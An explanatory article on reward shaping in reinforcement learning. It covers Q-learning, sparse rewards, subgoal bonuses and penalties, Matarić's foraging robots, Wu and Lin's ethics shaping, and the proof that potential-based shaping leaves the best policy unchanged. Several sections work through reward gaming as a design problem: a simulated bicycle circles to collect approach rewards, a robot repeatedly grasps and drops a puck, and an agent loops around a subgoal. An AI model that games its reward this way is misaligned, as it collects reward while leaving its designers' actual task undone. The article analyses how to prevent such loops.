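# Rewarding Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning When the Designer's Knowledge Is Incomplete

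## How extra reward for intermediate states works, and what designers may not know

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that arrives after each action, and the designer decides what earns it. For many tasks, the obvious choice is to reward only the finished job, such as by giving one point when a robot reaches the right room or a chess program wins. This describes the task exactly, but the agent may take a very long time to earn its first point. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for intermediate states they believe are helpful and subtract reward for those they believe are harmful. Engineers did this with foraging robots in the 1990s and do it now with language models that browse the web. But designers seldom know all the helpful states,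 what each one is worth, or whether it lies on the best route, and a misplaced bonus can make the agent learn worse behavior than it would have learned from the original reward.

### Returns, values and Q-learning

The basic terms come from the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018). At every step the agent is in some *state*, such as being on a particular square of a maze and holding a key. It takes an *action*, and the environment supplies a reward and a new state. Many tasks are divided into *episodes*, such as single games of chess or trips through a maze, and the task starts over after each one. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent learns by changing that rule based on experience.

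What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. Discounting matters a lot when the only reward comes at the end. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that earns 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and that shows no sign of improving. Every escape has a return of exactly 1 however long it takes, so escaping faster doesn't increase the return.

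A *value function* gives the expected return from each state, or from each action in each state. The second form, written Q(s, a), is the handier one for choosing: an agent that had the correct Q for the best policy could act perfectly by taking the action with the highest number in whatever state it found itself. It has to estimate those numbers from experience, and the best-known method for doing so is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. After every single step the agent makes one correction:

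Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ max Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

S is the state the agent was in, A is the action it took, R is the reward that followed, and S′ is the state it reached. The term max Q(S′, a) is the highest estimate among the actions a available in S′. So R + γ max Q(S′, a) is a new estimate of the action's value, which combines one step of real experience with the agent's existing estimate of what comes after. The square brackets contain the difference between the new estimate and the old one. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the agent adds to the old estimate, and the arrow means that the result replaces the old entry. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally takes one at random, because it cannot improve its estimates for actions it never tries.

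### Why a reward at the end teaches slowly

A *sparse reward* is a task reward that is zero almost everywhere. The usual example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. As *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Berg and Kudenko, 2023) describes it, the player must climb three ladders and a rope and dodge an enemy to reach a key before receiving any reward. The paper identifies two difficulties. The agent must first find the goal by chance, then work out which of its many actions deserve the credit. Marvin Minsky called the initial aimless wandering the "plateau problem" in 1961.

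Both difficulties show up in a corridor of ten squares. The agent starts in square 1, can step left or right, and earns a task reward of 1 on entering square 10, where the episode ends. A step left from square 1 hits the wall and leaves it in place. At first all estimates are zero, so the agent moves at random and takes an average of 90 steps to reach the goal, while the direct walk takes nine. For a corridor of n squares the average is n(n − 1), which gives 380 steps for twenty squares and 9,900 for a hundred. A corridor is also the easiest case, since it has no side turnings or enemies.

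Credit for reaching the goal spreads backward slowly. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the agent's estimate for "right" in square 9 rises from 0 to 0.1 when it first steps from there into the goal. No other estimate changes, because every earlier step was between squares with zero estimates. In the next episode, the step from 8 to 9 raises the estimate for "right" in square 8 to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. Even an agent that happened to walk straight to the goal every time would need nine episodes to raise the estimate for "right" in square 1 above zero, and it would then be less than a billionth. Sutton and Barto show the same slow progress in a maze of 47 squares, where halfway through the second episode plain Q-learning has produced a preferred direction only in the square next to the goal. Methods that correct several earlier steps at once spread credit faster, but they don't help the agent reach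 the goal for the first time.

It is easier to see the spreading if one takes chance out of it. Suppose the computer has a map of the corridor and, in each *sweep*, recalculates the value V of every square at once from the values of the previous sweep:

new V(s) = the larger, over the two actions, of r + γ × old V(s′)

Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the square it leads to. This procedure is called value iteration. All values start at zero. The first sweep gives square 9 a value of 1, the second gives square 8 a value of 0.9, and each later sweep reaches one more square. A square d steps from the goal gets its value, γ to the power d − 1, at sweep d, so the start, which is nine steps away, gets its value at the ninth sweep.

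Next, place a bonus of 0.5 on square 5, roughly halfway, which the agent collects on its first arrival there in each episode and not again. (Strictly, the state must then record whether the agent has already had it. The values below are those that the agent meets on its way: before the bonus in squares 1 to 4, after it from square 5 on.)

| Sweep | Square newly reached, task reward only | Squares newly reached, with a bonus on square 5 |
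|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 (value 1.00) | 9 (1.00) and 4 (0.50) |
| 2 | 8 (0.90) | 8 (0.90) and 3 (0.45) |
| 3 | 7 (0.81) | 7 (0.81) and 2 (0.41) |
| 4 | 6 (0.73) | 6 (0.73) and 1 (0.36) |
| 5 | 5 (0.66) | 5 (0.66) |
| 6 | 4 (0.59) | none left |
| 7 | 3 (0.53) | |
| 8 | 2 (0.48) | |
| 9 | 1 (0.43) | |

Value now spreads from two places at once, and after five sweeps an agent that always takes the more promising step will walk from one end of the corridor to the other. The number of sweeps needed depends on the longest stretch between two rewards rather than on the whole distance. The agent can behave correctly well before its value estimates are correct. After five sweeps, the value of the goal has yet to pass through square 5 to the squares before it, and the estimate for square 1 rises from 0.36 to 0.79 by the ninth sweep. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy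 Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same spread of value in a small grid with walls.

The bonus also helps with the first difficulty. A randomly moving agent reaches square 5 after 20 steps on average, so it can start learning long before it first reaches the goal.

The same update handles penalties, which are negative rewards. If there were a pit beside the corridor and falling in gave a reward of -0.5, a single fall would push the estimate for that action below zero, and the agent would then avoid it except when exploring. This can save a lot of time, but penalties don't show where the goal is, so an agent with penalties alone may learn what to avoid and still wander.

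### Two rewards, and two ways of keeping score

In symbols, the designer replaces the task reward R with a *shaped reward*:

R′ = R + F

F is the *shaping reward*. It is positive for a bonus and negative for a penalty, and in the corridor it is zero on all other steps. The technique is attractive because the learning method stays the same and just receives R′ instead of R. The danger is that the agent now maximises R + F, while the designer still cares only about R.

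Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding subgoals for this reason. Their example is a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces and finds a way to capture them even though it loses the game. They think designers should use reward to tell the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved", and put any useful hints into the agent's initial value estimates. This advice is generally sound, but many designers add subgoal bonuses anyway, and one type of bonus, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged.

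The bonus can also lead the agent to a worse route. Suppose the corridor has a side passage from square 2 straight to square 8 that the designer doesn't know about. The quickest trip now takes four steps and has a return of 0.73. The full corridor takes nine steps and has a task return of only 0.43, but it passes the bonus, which raises the shaped return to 0.79. An agent that learns perfectly from the shaped reward will therefore always walk past the passage, even though taking it would give a higher task return.

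A bonus can affect both *learning speed*, which is how much experience the agent needs before it does the task well, and *final performance*, which is how well it does on the task reward alone once learning has levelled off. A bonus can speed up learning but lower final performance, as it does here, and a poor bonus can slow learning without lowering final performance. *Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping* (Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2013) lists lost time and lost reward as separate harms of a faulty plan.

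Both measures have to exclude the bonuses. By shaped return, the agent that misses the side passage looks better than one that uses it, 0.79 against 0.73. In *The Mechanism Matters*, Syed (2026) avoids this by training agents on R + F and evaluating them on R. Syed reports the area under the learning curve (task reward plotted against training time) and the share of training runs that end with the task solved. The area is a convenient measure of learning speed, but it also depends on final performance, because an agent that levels off higher has more area under its curve. In one comparison, Sutton and Barto separate the two more cleanly by averaging over the first 100 episodes for early performance and over 100,000 for long-run performance. Few designers can run 100,000 episodes on a real robot, and if they stop training early, they can't distinguish an agent that learns slowly from one that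 would still perform badly after more training.

### Five gaps in what the designer knows

The side passage caused trouble because the designer's knowledge was incomplete, which can happen in several ways. In an example from the paper by Müller and colleagues, a household robot has to pick up a green key, unlock a green door, pick up a blue key, unlock a blue door and recharge its battery at some point along the way to its goal.

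**The designer knows only some of the useful states.** For example, a designer might remember the keys and doors but forget the charging station. Efthymiadis and colleagues use a maze in which the agent earns 100 points at the exit for each flag it has picked up, and they give it a plan that omits some of the flags. The shaping reward draws the agent towards the listed flags, but the agent must find the others without help. They treat a plan that lists flags the agent cannot collect as a separate case. Syed similarly distinguishes how much relevant knowledge the designer supplies from whether that knowledge is correct. A designer who knows only that the key opens the door can supply less than one who also knows that the door blocks the way to the goal, but what they both know is correct.

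**The sign is known but not the size.** The designer is sure that picking up the green key is good but doesn't know whether it should earn 0.1 or 10. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) treats this as normal, because people's judgement is biased and turning it into numbers is often imperfect. In the corridor with the side passage, a bonus of 0.4 would have left the short way slightly better, but a bonus of 0.5 made the longer way better. A designer who did not know about the passage could not have worked this out.

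**The designer may not know the order of the subgoals.** The robot must recharge, but the designer cannot say whether it should do so after the first door or the second. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes totally ordered subgoals, where each has one fixed successor, from partially ordered ones, where several may come next. If the designer guesses a full order and rewards each subgoal only in its turn, a robot that sensibly recharges earlier than the designer guessed gets no extra reward for it.

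**The subgoal lies off the best route.** Square 5 is on one route to the goal, but the side passage gives a shorter route that bypasses it. This gap in the designer's knowledge is hard to notice because the agent still reaches the goal.

**The state helps only in some circumstances.** An agent must recharge if its battery starts low, but recharging wastes time if the battery starts full, and the designer may not know which it will be. Similarly, an expert who cannot tell two keys apart may reward picking up either one, although only the green key opens the green door. A fixed bonus for holding a key or visiting the charger therefore cannot be right in every episode, whatever its size.

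## Foraging robots and simulated drivers: bonuses for helpful events and penalties for harmful ones

In an early experiment on real robots at MIT, the designer knew most of the useful states in advance. Matarić (1994), in *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*, gave up to four wheeled robots the task of finding pucks and carrying them to a home region. Each robot had a gripper, sensors for bumps and nearby obstacles, and a radio that helped it work out its position. The robots learned at the same time in a small arena, so they often got in each other's way.

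### Four robots and a table of 64 numbers

A robot's full state would include its position, every sensor reading and the positions of the other robots. No robot could try every action in every such state before its battery ran out. Matarić therefore reduced the state to 16 possible conditions, defined by four yes-or-no facts: whether the robot has a puck, whether it is at home, whether another robot is near, and whether it is night. An internal clock divided the robot's time into days and shorter nights.

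The actions were also coarse. The robot chose among four ready-made behaviors rather than motor commands: wandering, heading home, moving away from other robots, and resting. To learn which behavior suited each of the 16 conditions, it had to fill in a table of 16 × 4 = 64 numbers. Matarić programmed the rest as reflexes. A robot closed its gripper whenever it detected a puck between its fingers, opened it on reaching home, and steered away from obstacles.

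Even this small table was hard to learn with a single reward for delivering a puck, because a robot could not choose which condition it would face next and another robot might interrupt it at any moment. So Matarić added two kinds of reward. One kind followed particular events, and the other came from *progress estimators*, functions that measure whether the robot is getting closer to a current aim and reward it accordingly before it gets there.

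| What happens | Reward | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The robot grasps a puck | positive | event |
| It drops a puck at home | positive | event |
| It drops a puck away from home | negative | event |
| Night ends and it is at home | positive | event |
| Night ends and it is elsewhere | negative | event |
| With another robot near, it increases the distance | positive | progress |
| With another robot near, it fails to do so | negative | progress |
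| With a puck, it gets nearer to home | positive | progress |
| With a puck, it gets farther from home | negative | progress |

The learning rule was simpler than Q-learning. For each condition c and behavior b, the robot kept a running total of all the reward R it had received while using that behavior in that condition:

A(c, b) = sum of R so far

At each event, the robot added the reward to the relevant total, ended its current behavior and picked another. It chose a behavior it had not yet tried in the new condition or, if it had tried them all, the one with the highest total. The method uses no discount factor and does not estimate later rewards, so credit never spreads backward from one condition to an earlier one. A robot without a puck can learn to wander only because grasping a puck earns a reward. If only delivery earned a reward, the total for heading home would rise, but the total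 for wandering would not change.

Progress estimators helped in three ways, according to Matarić. They made the robot less sensitive to errors, because one false reward from a faulty sensor has little effect when the robot receives a steady stream of mostly correct rewards. They also reduced the effect of lucky accidents. A robot that happens to enter the home region while wandering with a puck gets credit for wandering, but rewards for approaching home soon raise the total for heading home above the total for wandering. Finally, an estimator could end a behavior that was making no progress. Without one, a robot had no reason to stop wandering, since wandering might always succeed eventually. Matarić's *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (1996) describes the estimators as "partial internal critics", each of which measures progress towards only one goal.

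### What twenty trials of each reward showed

Matarić compared three set-ups, running twenty 15-minute trials of each. Most trials reached a steady state after about ten minutes. She measured the share of the 16 conditions in which the robot had learned the correct behavior. She had worked out the correct policy by hand from earlier foraging experiments and checked it against alternatives.

| Rewards | Learning rule | Share of the correct policy learned |
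|---|---|---|
| Delivering a puck at home | Q-learning | at most one third |
| All five events | running totals | at least one half, about 60% on average |
| All five events and both progress estimators | running totals | at least two thirds |

When delivery was the only reward, the robots consistently learned the few condition-behavior pairs that led immediately to reward, but little else. The event rewards helped them learn many of the other pairs, but they still spent too long wandering and grasping when they should have been going home. The progress estimators largely fixed this problem.

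The ranking is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the rewards. The first set-up differs from the other two in its learning rule as well as its reward. Matarić argued that Q-learning could not make use of discounting here, because other robots kept interrupting and the order of a robot's behaviors had no useful pattern. That may be right, but a fourth set of trials, using Q-learning with all the rewards, would have shown how much of the gain came from the rewards. The estimators both rewarded the robot and interrupted it, so either effect could explain the improvement from the second set-up to the third.

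Another problem is that the measure counts agreement with the designer's own policy rather than pucks brought home, so it can't show whether the bonuses led the robots to do worse or better than that policy. One table in the thesis suggests how the bonuses could lead a robot away from the policy. It lists the totals that one robot learned with all the rewards, and they match the hand-made policy in 15 of the 16 conditions. The exception is when the robot is carrying a puck by day, away from home, with another robot nearby. It should head home, but the total was 100 for wandering and 95 for heading home. This is probably because almost any movement away from the other robot earned the progress reward, whether or not it brought the puck closer to home.

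Matarić's knowledge was also incomplete. A robot with a puck could measure its distance from home, but a robot without one could not measure its distance from an undiscovered puck, so searching had no progress estimator. The conditions for searching took longer to learn than the others, and their totals fluctuated more at first. By contrast, not knowing the exact sizes of the rewards mattered little. Matarić tried different weights for the events and the two estimators and found that learning was no faster or more stable with one set than another. According to the thesis, this is because the subgoals in this task are independent, so getting better at one does not make the robot worse at another. Subgoals are not independent in many other tasks, including the corridor with the side passage.

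Balch's simulation in *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* separates learning speed from final performance more clearly. Balch trained teams of one to eight simulated robots to sort red and blue objects into matching bins, and counted the objects they delivered in a fixed time. All the robots used Q-learning, so only the reward differed. Some earned reward only for their own deliveries. Others received a version of Matarić's scheme, with a bonus for picking up an object, a penalty for dropping it outside a bin, and rewards for progress towards the bin.

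The robots with the extra rewards settled on a stable policy soonest. But after a few hundred trials, they delivered almost exactly as many objects as the robots with the plain reward, and both did about as well as the best program that Balch had written by hand. This fits with Matarić's result, because fifteen minutes of training on a real robot is early in the learning process, when extra rewards help most. Balch concluded that designers should generally prefer the plain reward, which involves less of the programmer's bias, and use the extra rewards when learning has to be quick.

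### Why a bonus for grasping needs a penalty for dropping

The penalty for dropping a puck away from home may look unnecessary, since a robot that drops its puck already misses the reward for delivering it. It is there because of the bonus for grasping. Suppose a robot can open and close its gripper whenever it likes and earns 1 for each grasp. It can then stand beside a puck, pick it up, drop it and pick it up again. With γ = 0.9 and a grasp on every other step, the return is

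1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … = 5.26

and the robot never has to go anywhere. Carrying the puck home might take dozens of steps, during which the robot could have collected many more grasp bonuses. This is a simple example of a reward loop, the same fault that made a simulated bicycle ride in circles in a later experiment.

If the robot also receives a penalty d each time it drops a puck away from home, a grasp followed one step later by a drop has a net value of 1 − 0.9d. The penalty must exceed about 1.11 to make this value negative. A penalty of 1, equal to the bonus, still leaves a net value of 0.1 because the penalty comes a step later and is discounted. Matarić's running totals don't discount rewards, so any penalty larger than the bonus is enough.

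Matarić's robots could not have exploited this loop fully, because grasping and dropping were reflexes. Their excessive wandering and grasping in the second set-up was a milder form of the same problem. Balch's robots chose when to pick up and release an object, and with the penalty they ended up delivering as many objects as the robots with the plain reward. Balch did not test the grasp bonus without the penalty, so the simulation doesn't show how often robots would otherwise have found the loop.

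The penalty prevents this reward loop only when the robot drops the puck away from home. If a robot can pick up a puck it has already delivered, it can earn both the grasp bonus and the delivery reward again without leaving the home region. The designer has to rule this out in some other way, for example by rewarding only the first delivery of each puck.

### Bonuses and penalties from records of human behavior

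Matarić wrote down the helpful and harmful events by hand, which was possible because there were only a few. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, considered tasks where the designer can't list them all. A shopping robot, for example, should help a lost child and report a wet floor, but its designer is unlikely to think of every such case. They proposed taking the bonuses and penalties from records of how people behave. Wu and Lin assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing, so records of people walking around a shopping district could be enough, even if those people aren't doing the robot's task.

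The method first turns the records into a human policy, written P_H(a), which is the estimated probability that action a is the right one in a given state. It depends on how often people took each action there:

P_H(a) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions)

Δ(a) is the number of times people took action a in that state, minus the average number for all actions. C is the confidence placed in the records, which Wu and Lin set to 0.95. The symbol ∝ means that the results must then be scaled to add up to 1. Since the Δ values in a state add up to zero, the formula simplifies to

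P_H(a) ∝ (C / (1 − C))^Δ(a) = 19^Δ(a)

So each additional record of an action makes it 19 times as probable relative to the others.

The agent has a policy of its own, P_Q(a), which gives higher probabilities to actions with higher value estimates. The method then compares the two. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

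D = sum over all actions of P_Q(a) × ln(P_Q(a) / P_H(a))

It is zero when the agent and the people behave alike. The shaping reward for taking action a is then

- −c_n × D, if the agent is more likely than people to take a, and P_H(a) is below a low threshold τ_n
- +c_p × D, if the agent is less likely than people to take a, and P_H(a) is above a high threshold τ_p
- 0 in all other cases

The first line penalises things people almost never do, and the second rewards things they nearly always do. The designer chooses the thresholds and the two scale factors, c_n and c_p.

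Wu and Lin tested this in three simulations. In the first, a robot crosses a 10 by 10 grid to fetch milk. It earns 20 for reaching the milk and loses 1 for each step before that. Of the 16 babies on the grid, five are crying. Entering a crying baby's square comforts it, but entering any other baby's square hurts it. The task reward ignores the babies, and there are 48,620 shortest routes, so the robot can choose one that treats the babies better without taking longer. The agent with the shaping reward hurt fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones than an agent without it, and it learned to reach the milk about as quickly. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people whose behavior it had learned from. They walked at random and responded only to babies next to them, while the agent's value estimates carried the bonuses back to earlier steps, which led it to plan a route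 past several babies.

The other two tasks involve driving. The agent loses 20 for a collision and gains 0.5 for driving straight. In one task, injured cats lie in some of the lanes, and the shaped agent hit significantly fewer of them, with no significant change in collisions or task reward. In the other, elderly people with dementia are trapped in the traffic, and the car rescues them by driving to where they are. The shaped agent rescued significantly more people but earned slightly less task reward, because it had to change lanes to reach them. The original reward was incomplete, and most people would gladly accept the lower reward in exchange for the extra rescues.

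These results show that the method can recover a rule from data that contain it, but Wu and Lin generated all the "human" behavior themselves, so the results don't show that records of real people contain such rules in a usable form. In the milk task, for instance, the simulated people avoided quiet babies and comforted crying ones with a probability of 0.95. Wu and Lin also tried a range of scale factors and reported the best results. A designer who doesn't know how large the penalties should be would have to do a similar search and would need some way to tell which result was best.

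The formula lets us calculate the effect of missing or wrong records. In this example, a state has four possible actions, people have been seen taking only action b, τ_n is 0.05, and c_n is 1. The last column gives the penalty for an agent that has settled on one of the other three actions.

| Number of records, all of b | P_H(b) | P_H of each other action | Penalty for another action |
|---|---|---|---|
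| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | none |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.045 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.992 | 0.003 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 0.9996 | 0.0001 | 8.8 |

With no records, all the actions are equally probable, neither threshold is crossed, and the agent gets only the task reward. A harmful action therefore goes unpunished if nobody had occasion to avoid it. This default is safer if the designer worries about spoiling the task, but it doesn't prevent harm in unusual situations, where people have left few records.

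Even a single record of someone turning left at a junction is enough to produce a penalty for going straight on, though that person may just have been going home. Wu and Lin are aware that habits unrelated to ethics could get into the data this way, so they require records of people with many different aims. This should work in busy places, where different errands cancel out, but it can't work in a state with only one or two records.

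More data won't help if most people are wrong. If 12 people walked past someone who needed help and 10 stopped, the formula makes walking past 361 times as probable as stopping. The agent would be rewarded for walking past unless it already did so as reliably as the formula implies people should. In the driving task with the cats, the simulated drivers make a debatable choice of this kind by prioritizing avoiding cats over avoiding collisions. The method passes that priority on to the agent whether or not the designer agrees.

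### What a mistaken penalty costs

Whether a mistaken penalty does any harm depends on its size and on the alternatives. Suppose that an agent has γ = 0.9 and a goal worth 10. One route reaches the goal in four steps, and another takes eight. The designer has put a penalty p on a state that the agent enters on the second step of the short route, in the belief that it is dangerous. In fact it is harmless. The returns are

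short route: 0.9³ × 10 − 0.9p = 7.29 − 0.9p

long route: 0.9⁷ × 10 = 4.78

The long route becomes better when 0.9p is more than 2.51, or p is above about 2.8. Below that, the agent still takes the short route and the mistake doesn't affect the final policy. Above it, the agent takes twice as many steps as necessary, and its task return falls by about a third, from 7.29 to 4.78. Increasing the penalty further does no more damage, because the agent no longer incurs it.

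That changes if there is no clean route. The agent must then choose between the short route and not going at all. If it can stand still forever without penalty, doing so has a return of 0, which is better than taking the short route when 0.9p > 7.29, or p > 8.1. The agent then does nothing, even though it has learned correctly from its rewards. Designers who penalise language-model agents for errors run a similar risk.

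Mistaken penalties along one route add up. If the third step also carries the penalty p, the agent loses 0.9p + 0.81p, and standing still is best when p exceeds about 4.3. A cautious designer who puts a moderate penalty on everything that looks doubtful can therefore stop the agent from moving, even if no single penalty would.

The limits also depend on the rest of the reward, as the following figures for a single penalty show.

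| Setting | Penalty that makes the long route best | Penalty that makes standing still best, if there is no clean route |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | above 2.8 | above 8.1 |
| γ = 0.99 | above 0.39 | above 9.8 |
| γ = 0.9, and every step costs 1 | above 5.3 | above 15.4 |

With γ = 0.99, delay hardly reduces the agent's return, so even a small penalty on a state is enough to make it take the long route. Adding a penalty for every step has the opposite effect, because it lowers the return from taking the long route and from standing still, which now loses 1 per step. This makes the agent less sensitive to a penalty on a state, whether that penalty is mistaken or correct. If the flagged state were dangerous, a penalty of 4 would keep the agent out of it in the first setting but not in the third.

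The same limits apply to penalties from human records. With c_n = 1, a single misleading record gives an agent that has settled on the short route a penalty of about 3.1, more than the 2.8 needed to make the detour worthwhile. Three such records give it a penalty of 8.8, above the limit of 8.1. In Wu and Lin's method the penalty also shrinks as the agent acts more like the people in the records, so an agent may waver between the two routes instead of giving up the short one for good.

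A penalty too small to change the best policy can still delay learning. As with the pit beside the corridor, once the agent has entered the flagged state, it avoids that state except when exploring, and it has not yet learned anything about the goal. Suppose the agent has four actions and picks one at random a tenth of the time. From a neighboring state, it will then enter the flagged state only one time in 40, compared with one in four for an agent with no preference. If the only route to the goal passes through the flagged state, the agent may need about ten times as many attempts to get through, and until it does, it cannot learn that the goal is worth the penalty.

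## The bicycle that rode in circles, and a form of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Matarić's penalty for dropping a puck kept her robots from earning the same bonus repeatedly. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, at first left out the matching penalty. Their agent had to learn two things at once, balancing a simulated bicycle and riding it to a goal. It used Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, rather than the one with the highest estimate, and corrects several earlier steps at once.

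An agent that is still learning to ride a bicycle keeps falling over, so it will almost never reach a distant goal by chance. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal, but they did not penalise it for driving away. In a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and that it earned this reward by doing so.

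Suppose the goal was 1,000 metres away and the agent earned one point for each metre it moved closer, with no penalty for moving away. A circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle 60 metres closer and then back again, so each lap earns 60 points. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points once, and circling earns more than that by the end of the 17th lap. If later rewards count for less, however, circling forever is worth more only when a reward earned after 1,000 metres of riding keeps at least 68% of its value, even leaving out the reward for arriving. So the bicycle may have found the best policy for the reward it was given, or it may have fallen into a habit that the reward never corrected.

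Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got the bicycle to the goal. The fault can occur in any task where the agent can earn a bonus more than once.

### When circling pays more than arriving

Take an agent with γ = 0.9 that earns a bonus b each time it enters a subgoal. A goal worth 10 lies three steps beyond. If the agent steps out of the subgoal and back in forever, it earns the bonus on every second step:

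b + γ²b + γ⁴b + … = b / (1 − γ²) = 5.26b

If it enters once and goes on to the goal, it earns

b + γ³ × 10 = b + 7.29

Looping has the higher return when 4.26b is more than 7.29, or b is above about 1.71. With a bonus of 2, looping has a return of 10.53 and finishing has a return of 9.29, so an agent that learns perfectly will loop, and its task return will be 0 instead of 7.29. It will never leave the loop, because it faces the same choice each time it enters the subgoal.

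For a lap of k steps and a goal worth G that lies m steps beyond the subgoal, looping wins when

b > γ^(m − k) × (1 − γ^k) × G

The limit varies a lot with the details:

| Setting (goal worth 10) | Looping wins when b exceeds |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, two-step lap, goal 3 steps away | 1.71 |
| The same, and every step costs 1 | 3.25 |
| The same as the first row, but a ten-step lap | 13.6 |
| The same as the first row, but the goal is 20 steps away | 0.29 |
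| The same as the first row, but γ = 0.99 | 0.20 |

The last two rows are a problem in practice because designers add bonuses mostly when the goal is far away. They then tend to choose a γ close to 1, since otherwise the goal would be worth almost nothing at the start. A distant goal and a γ close to 1 both make even small bonuses dangerous.

With no discounting, an agent that keeps repeating a loop with a net gain will eventually earn more than it would by reaching the goal. Klassen illustrates this with four states in a row, where the agent loses 1 for every step and the last state leads to a goal worth 100. The designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Going straight to the goal from the first state earns 106 in total. The agent can match that by going back and forth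 for 212 steps, and it earns more if it continues.

### Taking the bonus back

The obvious remedy is to penalize the agent for leaving the subgoal. As with the dropped puck, the penalty comes one step after the bonus, so it must be b/γ to cancel a bonus of b exactly. The following table compares the three designs for a bonus of 2.

| Charge for leaving | Return from looping | Return from finishing | Looping wins when b exceeds |
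|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.53 | 9.29 | 1.71 |
| 2, the same as the bonus | 1.05 | 7.49 | 17.1 |
| 2.22, the bonus divided by γ | 0 | 7.29 | never |

If the agent waits in the subgoal before leaving, the penalty for leaving comes even later and is discounted more. The designer can correct for this by also giving a small penalty for each step of waiting.

A single formula does all of this. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which estimates how promising the state is. The shaping reward for a step from s to s′ is then

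F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the subgoal has a potential of 2.22 and every other state has a potential of 0, the agent receives a bonus of 0.9 × 2.22 = 2 for entering the subgoal and a penalty of 2.22 for leaving it. Each step it waits there brings a penalty of 0.1 × 2.22 = 0.22. If the agent enters, waits one step and leaves, the discounted total is 2 − 0.9 × 0.22 − 0.81 × 2.22 = 0. The total is 0 however long the agent waits before leaving, and if it never leaves, the waiting penalties gradually cancel the whole bonus.

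The same formula fixes the problem in the corridor with the side passage from square 2 to square 8. A one-time bonus of 0.5 on square 5 made the long way worth 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the passage. If the designer instead gives square 5 a potential of 0.56, the agent still earns 0.5 on entering it but gives the bonus back on leaving. The long way is then worth 0.43, as it was before shaping, so the agent takes the passage even if the designer didn't know it existed.

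However, a potential on only one square gives the agent little guidance. Once the agent reaches square 5, stepping forward brings the same penalty as stepping back, so the shaping reward doesn't help it choose where to go next. Keeping the potential at least as high on the squares beyond the subgoal helps.

### Why the best policy stays the same

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that if the bonus F has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), every policy that is optimal for R + F is also optimal for R, and vice versa. This property is called *policy invariance*. The potential Φ can be any function of the state, even a poorly chosen one.

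The quickest way to see why is to add up the shaping rewards along a path. For three steps through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, with their discounts, they are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂))

The terms for s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. What remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For a path of T steps it is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Sums that collapse like this are called telescoping sums. If the path never ends and the potentials stay within some limit, the term containing γᵀ shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change where it started, so the shaping reward adds the same amount to every policy's return.

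This rules out profitable loops, though Bahrpeyma (2026) cautions in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that steps within a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards. These rewards don't give a looping policy a higher total than any other policy.

A second proof, which Klassen sets out step by step, deals with the values of single actions. It starts from the Bellman equation, which the optimal action values Q* must satisfy:

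Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

E stands for the average over the states that might follow, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the brackets, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again, putting the subtracted copy inside the maximum. This is allowed because Φ(s′) is the same for all actions in s′. The result is

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

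The middle terms are F. If we write Q̂ for Q* − Φ, the equation becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the shaped reward. With γ below 1 it has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the optimal action values of the shaped task. These differ from the original task's values by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the best action in each state doesn't change.

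The same subtraction works for the values of any policy, not just the optimal one, which is useful because real agents rarely reach the exact optimum. If an agent's shaped return from some state is 0.1 below the best possible shaped return, its task return from that state is also 0.1 below the best possible task return.

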